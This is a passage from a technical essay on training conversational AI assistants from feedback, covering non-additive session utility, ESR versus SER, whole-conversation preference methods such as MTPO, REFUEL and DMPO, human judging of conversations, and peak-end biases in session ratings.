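Ordinary conversations easily violate the fifth axiom. A user may prefer a reply with a good joke to one without it, but prefer the one without it if the previous reply told the same joke. No fixed score for a reply containing the joke is right in both cases, and $\gamma(t)$ would have to be negative to produce the reversal.

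Some advice works only when complete. Suppose an assistant explains how to move a website to a new host in four messages. The fourth message is useless to someone who never got the first three, and a user who stops after the third may have no working website. The value comes from the full set of instructions, so any division of it among the four messages is arbitrary.

Some users want variety. Someone who asks for a dinner idea every evening might rank lentil curry first on any given evening but not want it seven evenings in a row. Raters who each see one evening would choose the curry every time, and each would be right about that evening. A rater can catch a repeated joke by reading the conversation so far, but the repeated curry is harder to catch because the earlier dinners are in other sessions.

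### Ten replies with two qualities

An invented example shows how much this can cost. Say a user wants both thoroughness and brevity from a session: some questions answered in depth, and others dealt with quickly. Each reply contributes an amount of each, and the session's utility is

$$U = \sqrt{\text{total thoroughness} \times \text{total brevity}}$$

so a session with none of one quality is worth nothing. Reply A is long and careful and contributes (1, 0). Reply B is a single line and contributes (0, 1). Reply C is a compromise and contributes (0.4, 0.4).

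A rater who applies $U$ to single replies scores C at 0.4 and both A and B at 0, so C wins every comparison. An assistant trained on these labels replies with C ten times, for totals of (4, 4) and $U = 4$. Five A's and five B's would total (5, 5), for $U = 5$.

The mix delivers more of both qualities, so anyone who wants more of each would prefer it under any formula, not just the square root. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar case with actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two gives a higher discounted total on both measures than repeating the third whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

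Raters usually see the conversation so far, which helps. Suppose they judge how much each reply would add to the session's $U$ at that point. Only C adds anything at the first turn, so they pick it, and they pick it again at the second. The totals are now (0.8, 0.8), and A adds exactly as much as C, because $\sqrt{1.8 \times 0.8} = 1.2$. If they pick A here, they then alternate between B and A, and the session ends with $U = 4.8$. This removes most of the loss, even though these raters don't consider later replies.

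Raters who judge by regret, as in the model that Knox and colleagues proposed, would also look ahead. A session that starts with A can still reach a utility of 5, while one that starts with C can reach at most $\sqrt{5.4 \times 4.4} \approx 4.87$. These raters would favor A, but the gap is only 0.13, so under the logistic formula they would choose it only about 53% of the time. In principle, then, reply labels can support the right mix even when utility isn't a sum of fixed scores, but only if raters know what the session has already supplied, how many replies remain and how the user values the totals.

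### One session or the average over many

Now consider an assistant that gives ten A's in half of its sessions and ten B's in the other half. Every session has $U = 0$, so the assistant is useless if $U$ applies to individual sessions. It is ideal if $U$ applies to the average totals, which are (5, 5) and give $U = 5$.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several goals at once, have names for the two readings. Write $\mathbf{G}$ for the list of a session's totals, here thoroughness and brevity. The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility function to each session and then averages, while the scalarised expected return (SER) averages the totals first:

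$$\text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[U(\mathbf{G})\big], \qquad \text{SER} = U\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big)$$

A third possibility is to apply the function to each reply and add up the results. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) call this "returns of scalarised rewards" in *It's a matter of timescale*. The three assistants score as follows.

| Assistant | $U$ of each reply, summed | $U$ of each session (ESR) | $U$ of average totals (SER) |
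|---|---|---|---|
| Ten C's in every session | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Five A's and five B's in every session | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All A's in half the sessions, all B's in the rest | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If utility were a fixed weighted sum of the two qualities, the three columns would agree for every assistant, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. They can differ only when utility is a non-linear function of the two qualities.

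Roijers and colleagues suggest using SER when the same person uses the system many times and the benefits accumulate, and ESR when a person uses it only once or a few times, or when each session serves a different person. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. A patient choosing a treatment is like the second commuter, because they will go through it once and can't average the result over repeated treatments.

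For assistants, ESR plausibly fits someone with a single tenancy dispute or one exam tomorrow. SER more naturally fits someone who practises a language every day and doesn't mind a long grammar lesson on Monday and a quick drill on Tuesday. Averaging over different people is a mistake. If the assistant gives half of its users only A's and the other half only B's, a developer who tracks average thoroughness and average brevity will see a perfect balance even though no user has benefited.

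SER also conflicts with the independence axiom if we treat single sessions as the outcomes. Ten A's are worth 0 and ten B's are worth 0, so by the first four axioms a coin toss between them is also worth 0, but SER values it at 5. The conflict disappears if we count a user's many sessions as one long history, because the user then receives both A's and B's. If a coin decides each session, the expected $U$ of the user's average totals is 2.5 after two sessions and about 4.7 after ten, so it takes a fair number of sessions to get close to SER's value of 5.

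Many people will care about more than one timescale. Mertens and colleagues compare this to exposure to a toxic substance, which can do harm through a large dose in one day, the total over a month or a low average dose over years. They simulated a workplace that assigns three employees of different skill to three hazardous tasks each day for 30 days. The agent trained for ESR rotated people and kept everyone's monthly exposure near the threshold, though some days went over the daily limit. The agent trained for SER mostly protected the two more skilled employees and left the third with the worst exposure. An agent trained for all three timescales did this even more strongly. The researchers take this as a sign that no schedule could keep everyone safe on every timescale.

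The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept. Each criterion had only three runs and its own training algorithm, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms. The underlying point doesn't depend on the simulation, and it also applies to conversations. One reply can contain dangerous advice, a session can end with the job half done, and a month of good sessions can still leave a student weak in one subject.

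### Weights fitted to reply labels

Developers who want an assistant to suit different people often describe each user by a set of weights, such as 60% thoroughness and 40% brevity. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) and *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) both use separate reward functions to score a single response on each quality, then combine the expected scores using the user's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. *LEMUR* (2026) describes an earlier system, Promptable Behaviors, that estimates the weights from demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories or a description in words.

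Fixed weights are a strong assumption. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single reward function can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for trading off several expected totals only if that rule is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum. This excludes rules such as "maximise whichever total is lower", except in trivial cases. They use a strict standard, in which the reward must rank the bad policies correctly as well as pick out the best one, arguing that the full ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

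Weights like these can predict the more likely winner of every comparison and still lead to the wrong mix of replies. Suppose the user with $U = \sqrt{\text{thoroughness} \times \text{brevity}}$ labels replies late in a session, after four A's and six B's, when the totals are (4, 6). Another A would raise $U$ by 0.58, a C by 0.41 and a B by 0.39, so the user tends to prefer A to C and C to B. Weights of 0.61 for thoroughness and 0.39 for brevity give A, C and B scores of 0.61, 0.40 and 0.39, which match that order.

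An assistant that maximises the weighted score will then give A every time. In a new session of ten replies, the totals are (10, 0) and $U = 0$. The weights reflected what this user was short of during labelling, but the developer treated them as a lasting preference for long answers.

Setting both weights to one half doesn't solve this. Ten A's, ten B's and an even mix all get a weighted total of 5, so the assistant has no reason to choose the mix. *AETDICE* (2026) gives a comparable case where utility is the sum of the logarithms of two totals. With equal weights, two of the three actions tie for best. Under SER, it is better to choose between those two at random, which gives a utility of $\log 25$ when calculated from average totals but only $\log 9$ from individual outcomes. Under ESR, the third action is best, with a utility of $\log 16$ either way.

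At the start of a session, a developer would at least get a warning. The user prefers C to both A and B, and no weights of the usual kind can reproduce that: C always scores 0.4, while the better of A and B scores at least 0.5. The natural remedy is a more flexible formula, such as

$$\text{score} = \text{thoroughness}^{\,w} \times \text{brevity}^{\,1-w}$$

which is the user's own utility function when $w = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Applied to single replies, it gives C a score of 0.4 and the others 0, and matches all the labels.

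However, it does so for any $w$ between 0 and 1. A user with $w = 0.8$ would produce identical labels but would be best off with eight A's and two B's, which is worth about 6.1 to them. Even a developer who learned the correct $w$ would get ten C's if they applied the formula to each reply and added up the scores, instead of applying it to the whole conversation. Collecting more of the same labels would not help, but asking the user to compare ten C's with an even mix of A's and B's would immediately reveal the mistake.

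### Putting the running totals into the state

Defenders of additive rewards can reasonably reply that these examples describe the situation incompletely. If the state includes the totals so far, each reply can earn exactly the change in $U$ that it causes, and the changes add up. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about an agent that dislikes variable results. Its best action depends on what it has already received, which violates the fifth axiom. Enlarging the state removes the violation.

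A state that includes the rewards an agent has already received is usually called an augmented state. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, show why an agent needs one. Their agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and then chooses between the same two rewards. Each component is summed over both rewards, and the agent's utility is the lower of the two sums. If the agent keeps track of the first reward, it can always choose the other one and score 4, but otherwise it will choose wrongly half the time and average 2.

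Within one conversation, an assistant can see every earlier reply, which gives it much of what it needs to judge how much the next reply would add. A reward model that takes the whole conversation as input could in principle work out the total utility before and after each reply and score the reply by the difference. The objection to additive rewards therefore applies only to scores that ignore the history.

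The changes also have to be used in a training method that counts later rewards. In a session of five A's followed by five B's, the A's each earn 0, the first B earns about 2.24, and the other four B's together earn about 2.76, for a total of 5. Standard training treats each reply as a separate problem, so it would never give an A at the start. It would make the same choices as the rater who looks only at the past and ends with 4.8.

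Planning without the totals fails for a related reason. Hayes and colleagues explain that a non-linear utility can't be split into the utility of what has happened plus the utility of what is still to come, and many reinforcement learning methods rely on that split. Here, five A's alone are worth 0, and so are five B's, but all ten together are worth 5.

Keeping totals makes the number of situations to learn about grow quickly, which Roijers and colleagues warn can make the problem intractable. With only replies A, B and C, there are 66 possible pairs of totals after ten replies and 5,151 after a hundred. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, study the geometric mean of several totals, which for two totals is $U$. They prove that even getting close to the best expected value is computationally intractable in general, but their learning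 algorithm did better in their experiments than methods based on fixed weights.

Vamplew and Foale emphasise a drawback that arises after training. An ordinary agent can stop receiving rewards once it has learned what to do, but an agent that acts on running totals needs someone or something to keep measuring them. For an assistant, that would mean scoring the thoroughness and brevity of every reply it gives to real users, probably with a learned model, which may supply only averages. In the example above, the model would record the first reward as (2, 2) every time, so the agent would again have to guess and would average 2. If a route worth a certain (3, 3) were available, it would now be the better choice. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise training the agent with the same estimated rewards it will have in use.

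Across sessions, the conversation history is no longer enough. To avoid suggesting lentil curry again, the assistant needs a record of what it suggested to this person on other evenings, and its reward model needs the same record during training. A dataset of separate prompts doesn't contain that record. Even with a complete record, the developer would have to know how the user values the totals to calculate the change each reply makes.

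## Comparing two whole conversations

If a user compared ten compromise replies with an even mix of long and short ones, that one comparison would show which set they prefer, which no number of labels on single replies could show. Comparing whole conversations requires this kind of judgement. Two conversations start from the same opening message. The assistant continues each one to its end with a person or a user simulator, and a judge then reads both and picks the better one.

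A judge comparing whole conversations no longer has to predict how each one will go. If the assistant asked for the user's nationality before answering a visa question, the transcript shows whether the user supplied it and whether the assistant used it well. The judge can also consider a repeated joke, a missing last step or a poor mix of long and short replies. This method doesn't assume that each reply has its own score or that a conversation's score is the sum of those scores. Enough comparisons will show how judges rank complete conversations with the same opening, whatever their reasons.

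A verdict on two ten-reply conversations doesn't show which of the twenty replies decided it, or how much better the chosen conversation was. Suppose assistant A gives users a conversation worth 11 six times in ten and one worth −50 the other four times, while assistant B always gives them one worth 10. Judges who always picked the better conversation would choose A's 60% of the time, although A's conversations are worth −13.4 on average. If judges made mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the frequency of those mistakes would give some information about the size of the difference, as it does for single replies.

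The transcript also ends with the conversation, so a judge can't see, for example, whether a student went on to pass an exam. And the judge has to pick one conversation as better even if both did harm, as both might if they kept someone chatting at three in the morning.

### How a verdict reaches single replies

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), a way to train on comparisons between two whole conversations.

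MTPO starts with a preference model, which the developer has trained on labelled pairs of conversations. The model takes two finished conversations and outputs the probability that a judge would prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't score each conversation separately, so it can represent circular preferences. For example, judges might prefer lively tutors to thorough ones, thorough tutors to patient ones and patient tutors to lively ones, which no set of individual scores can reproduce.

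Without scores there is nothing to add up or maximise, so MTPO looks for an assistant that no other assistant beats:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a conversation held by $\pi$ is preferred to one held by $\pi'$ from the same opening message. Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium. In the tutoring example, if the three preferences are equally strong, an assistant that picks each style a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any single style.

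The assistant searches for this solution by playing against itself. In each round it holds two conversations from the same opening, and the preference model estimates each one's chance of winning. The training program then needs to know how much each reply contributed. For this, Shani and colleagues define a Q-function based on preferences instead of rewards:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(h,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(c \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{k \ge t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)[h_k] \;\Big|\; h_t = h,\, y_t = y\Big]$$

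where $c$ is the finished conversation and the sum is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Leaving the penalty aside, $Q$ is the chance of winning the final comparison after giving reply $y$ to history $h$.

The rival $\pi'$ starts from the opening message, not from $h$, so the assistant's chances of winning from different histories are measured against the same rival conversations and can be compared. When a student asks for help with an essay, for example, the developer can compare the assistant's chance of winning after rewriting the essay with its chance after criticising the argument. Labels on single replies can't show which of the two leads to the better position. Chances can't be compared in this way across different opening messages. A 0.7 chance in a conversation about an essay and a 0.7 chance in one about a bug don't mean that the two users gained equally.

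Suppose a tutor opens half its conversations with a lecture and half by asking how the student likes to learn. Conversations that open with the question win 60% of their comparisons, and those that open with the lecture win 40%. The average is 50%, so the question has an advantage of +0.1 and the lecture −0.1. If the tutor then ignores the student's answer, and conversations like that win only 35% of the time, this second reply has an advantage of $0.35 - 0.6 = -0.25$. Over many conversations, training will make that reply less likely, even though some conversations containing it win.

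In practice, a second network learns to predict the chance of winning from each history, and the training program estimates advantages by comparing these predictions with how each conversation turned out. In the theory, the assistant then changes according to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid h) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid h)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid h)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta Q(h,y)}$$

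where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The first two factors hold the assistant near the starting model and its own previous version, while the third moves it towards replies with better chances. With $\eta = 1$, the tutor's probability of opening with the question would rise from 50% to about 55%, assuming the starting model also gave both openings equal probability.

Shani and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the equilibrium. Their proof covers an idealised assistant that stores a separate probability for every reply to every history. The method for language models approximates this with neural networks and drops the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the assistant.

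They also tried two alternatives, MTPO-τ and conversation-level RLHF. In MTPO-τ, a blend of the current assistant and the starting model holds the practice conversations. Conversation-level RLHF replaces the preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model that gives each finished conversation one score. This method still doesn't assume that a conversation's quality is the sum of the quality of its replies, but it assumes that one score per conversation can explain the judges' choices.

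### A simulated classroom

To test these methods, Shani and colleagues built Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model tries to teach a student model a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. They asked Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, to write lessons of roughly 10 to 15 turns. Each student had a preferred way of learning, such as hands-on activities, and a way of reacting to other methods, such as becoming anxious or rude. The teacher didn't know the student's preference in advance. They then trained two smaller T5 models on these lessons, one to play the teacher and one the student.

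Gemini also supplied the preference labels. Its instructions described a good lesson as one where the student understands the topic, the teacher explains it clearly and enthusiastically, and the student feels free to ask questions and disagree. The labels therefore reflect how good a lesson looked to Gemini, and nobody tested the student.

For comparison, the researchers trained teachers on labels for pairs of single replies. In one baseline, Gemini saw the lesson so far and two possible replies, and judged which would lead to a better interaction. This resembles telling human raters to consider the rest of the conversation. In the other, the models played out the lesson after each reply, and Gemini compared the finished lessons to decide which reply to prefer. The researchers used each kind of label with ordinary RLHF and with Nash-MD, a single-turn method that, like MTPO, searches for an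 equilibrium.

They ran one large tournament with Flan-T5, a smaller model, as the judge, and a second one between the main methods with Gemini as the judge. In the table, "single-turn RLHF" means the baseline in which Gemini forecast each reply's effect, and the starting model is the teacher before any preference training. Each number is the first method's win rate.

| Match-up | Flan-T5 judge | Gemini judge, 770 million parameters | Gemini judge, 3 billion parameters |
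|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF v. starting model | 0.836 | 0.794 | 0.705 |
| Conversation-level RLHF v. starting model | 0.788 | 0.836 | 0.899 |
| MTPO-τ v. starting model | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.959 |
| Conversation-level RLHF v. single-turn RLHF | 0.601 | 0.548 | 0.820 |
| MTPO-τ v. single-turn RLHF | 0.646 | 0.723 | 0.951 |
| MTPO-τ v. conversation-level RLHF | 0.588 | 0.712 | 0.861 |

(The paper's figures for the 0.951 match-up don't quite agree. It gives single-turn RLHF a win rate of 0.069, which would leave 0.931 for MTPO-τ.)

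Plain MTPO appeared only in the first tournament, where it beat single-turn RLHF with a score of 0.608 and lost to MTPO-τ with a score of 0.439. Playing out the lesson before labelling a reply brought no visible gain. RLHF with labels made this way won 0.485 of its comparisons against RLHF with forecast labels, and it lost to all three conversation-level methods, which scored between 0.592 and 0.634 against it.

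Comparing conversation-level RLHF with single-turn RLHF is the closest test of the label itself, since both use a Bradley–Terry reward model. At 770 million parameters, conversation-level RLHF is only narrowly ahead, at 0.548. With 1,000 test conversations, sampling error is at most about 0.016, but retraining the models can change the result by more than that. In the Flan-T5 tournament, the same match-up had a standard deviation of 0.06 across training runs. The result at 770 million parameters is therefore weak evidence that the conversation-level label helped. The 0.82 at 3 billion parameters is much stronger evidence.

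At the smaller size, the algorithm seems to have mattered more than the label. MTPO-τ won 71% of its comparisons against conversation-level RLHF, though both learned from verdicts on whole lessons. But looking for an equilibrium did not help by itself, since Nash-MD with forecast labels on single replies won only 37.2% of its comparisons against ordinary RLHF.

Shani and colleagues suggest three reasons for the advantage of conversation-level feedback. First, the effect of one reply on a whole lesson is hard to judge, so models trained on single-reply labels are inaccurate. This may affect Nash-MD more because it moves further from the starting model while optimizing for an inaccurate target. Second, labels based on played-out lessons go out of date as the teacher changes, since a reply's value depends on how the teacher continues the lesson. Third, labels on single replies compare only options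 that share a history, so they don't show whether a different path through the lesson would have been better. All three reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

The test also suits the conversation-level methods, because they were both trained and judged on verdicts about finished lessons, while the forecast baseline was trained on a different question. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, citing the small T5 models and the simulated environment. They add that their goal was to match Gemini's preferences, so human judges would have been only an indirect check. The experiment can't show whether training on people's verdicts would produce a better teacher, or whether real students would learn more from it.

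### Selling cars

Education Dialogue has no true reward to check against, so Shani and colleagues also used Car Dealer, an existing simulation in which a dealer model tries to sell a car for as much as possible. A language model extracts the sale price from the transcript, and that price is the reward. Simulated judges choose between conversations with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

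When every method could query the true prices or preferences during training, ordinary reinforcement learning on prices scored 58.4 and MTPO scored 57.1. The researchers describe this as equal performance, although the 95% confidence intervals (±0.3 and ±0.2) don't overlap. MTPO still came close, even though it learned only which of two conversations had won.

When the methods first had to learn a model from a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO scored 58.6 and conversation-level RLHF scored 53.2. MTPO's higher score is surprising because the simulated judges followed exactly the formula that RLHF assumes. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model. The score measures the dealer's gain, and a customer's utility would usually fall as the price rose.

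### Practising on another model's histories

Even an excellent label is of limited use if the assistant practises in the wrong situations. A common way to train on a dataset of conversations is to keep everything up to the last user message and train only the final reply. Another model wrote the earlier replies, but in use the assistant writes them itself, mistakes included. If the assistant tends to misread questions and the other model didn't, it will never practise recovering from a misreading.

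Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this covariate shift, where the situations in training differ from those in use. Short-sighted labels are a separate fault, since a label can ignore the future even in a history that the assistant often reaches, and labels that take full account of the future can still come from histories it never reaches.

Their method, REFUEL, addresses both. The current assistant talks to a user simulator until a randomly chosen turn, generating its own history $h$. It then writes two replies, $y$ and $y'$, and continues the conversation from each to the end. A reward model scores the finished conversations, $c$ and $c'$. The difference between the scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of $Q(h,y) - Q(h,y')$.

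The derivation then resembles DPO's, with the Q-value in place of a reply's score and the assistant's previous version in place of the starting model. Training minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid h)}\right] - \big[R(c) - R(c')\big]\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the score of a finished conversation. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and $\eta = 1$, the odds of $y$ over $y'$ should grow by a factor of $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$. REFUEL doesn't need the second network that MTPO uses to predict how a conversation will end, which saves a lot of memory.

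Gao and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-it in conversations of up to five turns. Llama-3.1-70B-it played the user, and an existing reward model scored the conversations. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model. The researchers also adapted three single-turn algorithms (RLOO, DPO and REBEL, the source of REFUEL's update rule) into versions that corrected one of the two faults or neither. The table gives average win rates over the five turns, in percent.

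| Training set-up | RLOO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset histories, last reply only | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| The assistant's own histories, last reply only | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Dataset histories, any reply, judged after playing on to the end | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| The assistant's own histories, any reply, judged after playing on to the end | – | – | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

Correcting either fault helped all three algorithms. Correcting the treatment of the future helped RLOO more, correcting the histories helped DPO more, and the two corrections helped REBEL equally. Each win rate at a single turn is based on 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any one gap.

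The gains came late in the conversation. REBEL with dataset histories and last-reply training began at 60.0% and fell to 48.4% by the fifth turn, while REFUEL rose from 55.2% to 58.6%. REFUEL's 8B model also beat Llama-3.1-70B-it on the fourth and fifth turns, though the larger model was well ahead on the first two and had the higher average, 61.2%.

In a second test, the user's messages came from a dataset and stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. On one of the two datasets, UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6% of its comparisons. REBEL won 73.4% when it trained on the last reply in its own histories, but only 34.4% when it trained on any reply in dataset histories, much worse than the model it started from. Accounting for later turns can therefore make an assistant worse when it trains on another model's histories.

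Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy whose conversations its training covers well, provided its regression errors are small. The proof doesn't guarantee the best possible assistant, because the method doesn't deliberately explore unusual conversations. The scores in their experiments came from an existing reward model, not from people comparing conversations. On UltraInteract, REBEL with dataset histories and last-reply training scored higher with the reward model than REFUEL (0.93 against 0.87), but GPT-4 preferred REFUEL's conversations more often.

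### Applying DPO to pairs of conversations

DPO's shortcut depends on two replies sharing a history, because the term that depends only on $h$ then cancels. Two whole conversations pass through different histories, so these terms remain. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) removes them with a method, DMPO, that penalises changes in how often the assistant reaches each combination of history and reply, rather than changes in its choices within each history. This leaves one constant for all histories. DMPO also divides each conversation's total by a factor that depends on its length, so that the constant cancels between conversations of different lengths.

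The resulting loss looks like DPO's, except that it adds up the log-probability ratios of all the replies in a conversation. With the first reply numbered 0, reply $t$ in a conversation of $T$ replies gets the weight

$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten replies, the first has a weight of 1, the sixth about 0.37 and the last about 0.06. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first reply counts, and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

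DMPO loses part of the advantage of comparing whole conversations, because its derivation assumes that judges compare discounted sums of rewards for single steps, adjusted for length. The user who wants five long replies and five short ones doesn't fit that assumption unless the reward for each reply depends on the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues also say that their loss is only an approximation in general, because each new history contains the old one, which limits the possible patterns of behaviour.

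They tested DMPO on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks, where a program can measure success, and reported that it outperformed other methods. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes using DMPO to train software agents that work through a command line. Automatic checks score complete attempts at a task, and DMPO trains on pairs of attempts in which one scored higher than the other. Other variants use smaller units than the whole conversation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), SDPO compares key segments of an interaction, and HPL divides long tasks into meaningful groups of actions.

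### People as judges

Human judges have compared whole conversations mostly to test finished models. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with single-reply comparisons, using older chatbots. Crowdworkers either chatted and chose between two replies at every turn, or read two finished chats of six exchanges each and said which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time.

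Neither method was always more sensitive. The researchers expected one chatbot, BlenderBot3B, to beat three others, and checked how clearly each method showed this. Against a version without a minimum reply length, BlenderBot3B won 77% of whole-conversation comparisons and won on most turns in 74% of the turn-by-turn chats. Against a much smaller model, the figures were 56% and 49%. But against a model not trained on dialogue, they were 70% and 93%. Smith and colleagues suspect that replies that make little sense in context are obvious during a chat but easier to miss in a transcript.

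The two methods took similar amounts of time. For each pair of models and question, whole conversations took about 6.0 hours of work and turn-by-turn choices took 5.7. Judges needed only about 67 seconds for each pair of chats, but the chats were short, and today's assistants write much more. If each conversation has ten replies of 150 words, a pair contains 3,000 words from the assistant. A labeller would need more than twelve minutes to read them and would give one verdict. Choosing between two replies at each of ten turns takes the same amount of reading and produces ten labels.

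Comparing two conversations may still be easier than rating one. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that judges need a consistent standard to score conversations one at a time, but not to choose between two. For that project, two researchers compared 400 pairs of dialogues by asking which one would make them more likely to come back as a user, so they were predicting a long-run signal.

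The choice of judge can change the result as much as the format. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), from Google's LearnLM team, compared tutoring models in blind tests. In each test, an educator played a student in one of 49 scenarios and talked to two models in turn. The 189 educators produced 1,333 pairs of conversations. Another 206 educators and experts then judged the transcripts, with about three people reading each pair.

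Those who had played the students rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals, but those who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o that "as a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. Both groups judged complete conversations and still disagreed about which had served the student better. Google was testing its own product, but the disagreement doesn't depend on which model was better. The team also notes that expert judges are expensive, and that a tutoring session shows only a small part of learning that takes weeks or months.

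Random variation in the user's responses is another problem. Chatbot Arena sends the same user messages to both models, which keeps the conversations comparable but prevents either model from steering its own conversation. The LearnLM team therefore gave each model a separate conversation, as it had in *LearnLM* (2024). In that study, the same person also played one scenario with two systems. But a person may phrase things differently the second time or have learned something from the first attempt. Such differences can decide which model wins, and a judge who reads the ending can mistake their effects for the model's skill.

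Suppose a better opening reply raises the chance that a student understands the topic from 50% to 60%. Judges prefer the conversation in which the student understood, and choose at random if both or neither did. The better opening wins only 55% of the time, so judges need about 400 comparisons to put its win rate two standard errors above 50%. At twelve minutes each, those comparisons take 80 hours of reading to evaluate one reply. A simulator and an AI judge can produce the comparisons for less money, but the verdicts then depend on how closely the simulated student resembles a real one.

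## Rating a whole session and dividing the rating among replies

A user who has just finished a conversation can rate the whole session with one number, such as one to five stars, without reading a transcript. Like an absolute rating of a single reply, a session rating can give different topics a common zero point, which a comparison of two conversations can't. But users rate from memory, and experiments with other kinds of experience show that such ratings can be far from the total of what people experienced.

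### How people rate an experience once it is over

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students held a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial, done with the other hand, began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, during which the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two chose the long one, even though it involved more pain in total.

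The students also turned a dial to report their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, discomfort was almost the same in the two trials, at 8.4 and 8.3. During the long trial's extra half minute, it fell by 2.65 on average. Of the 21 students who reported a clear fall, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice. Most remembered the long trial as the less uncomfortable one.

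Psychologists describe this pattern with two regularities. Under the peak–end rule, people rate a past experience close to the average of its most intense moment and its last moment. Duration neglect means that the experience's length has little effect on the rating. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people read discomfort scores supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. Peak and end together explained 94% of the variation in their judgements, and duration explained another 3%.

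Outside observers show the same bias. In a study of colonoscopies lasting between 4 and 69 minutes, duration had no significant effect on how patients rated the procedure afterwards, and the doctors and nurses who had watched also based their ratings on the worst and final moments. A labeller who rates a transcript may therefore be no less biased than the user. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the research on the peak-end rule and found a large and robust effect, stronger than the effects of duration, the beginning or the overall trend.

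Suppose we know how much each reply in a session was worth to the user, and the user rates the session only by its peak and its end.

| Worth of each reply | Sum | Peak | End | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 2 | 26 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 4, 7 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first session helped the user most but has the lowest rating. An assistant trained on these ratings would learn to leave out the last reply, which raises the rating from 5 to 8 but reduces the user's total benefit by 2. It would also have no reason to give three excellent replies instead of one. In a harmful session, another harmful reply can improve the rating. If one reply does 8 units of harm and a second does 4 more, the rating rises from −8 to −6 even though the total harm has increased.

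Ratings of assistants probably follow the rule less closely. The classic experiments measured pain, noise and reactions to short films, while a user often wants something other than a pleasant feeling and may still have the whole conversation on the screen. Kahneman and colleagues thought duration would matter when an experience is much longer or shorter than people expected, and suspected that the opening sometimes dominates.

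### Whether the remembered whole is what counts

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have left their hand in the water. A conversation rating can also be checked against what the user would choose at the time. After three replies worth 8 each, a user would presumably accept a fourth worth 2, since it is better than nothing. If that reply lowers their rating of the session, the rating conflicts with that choice.

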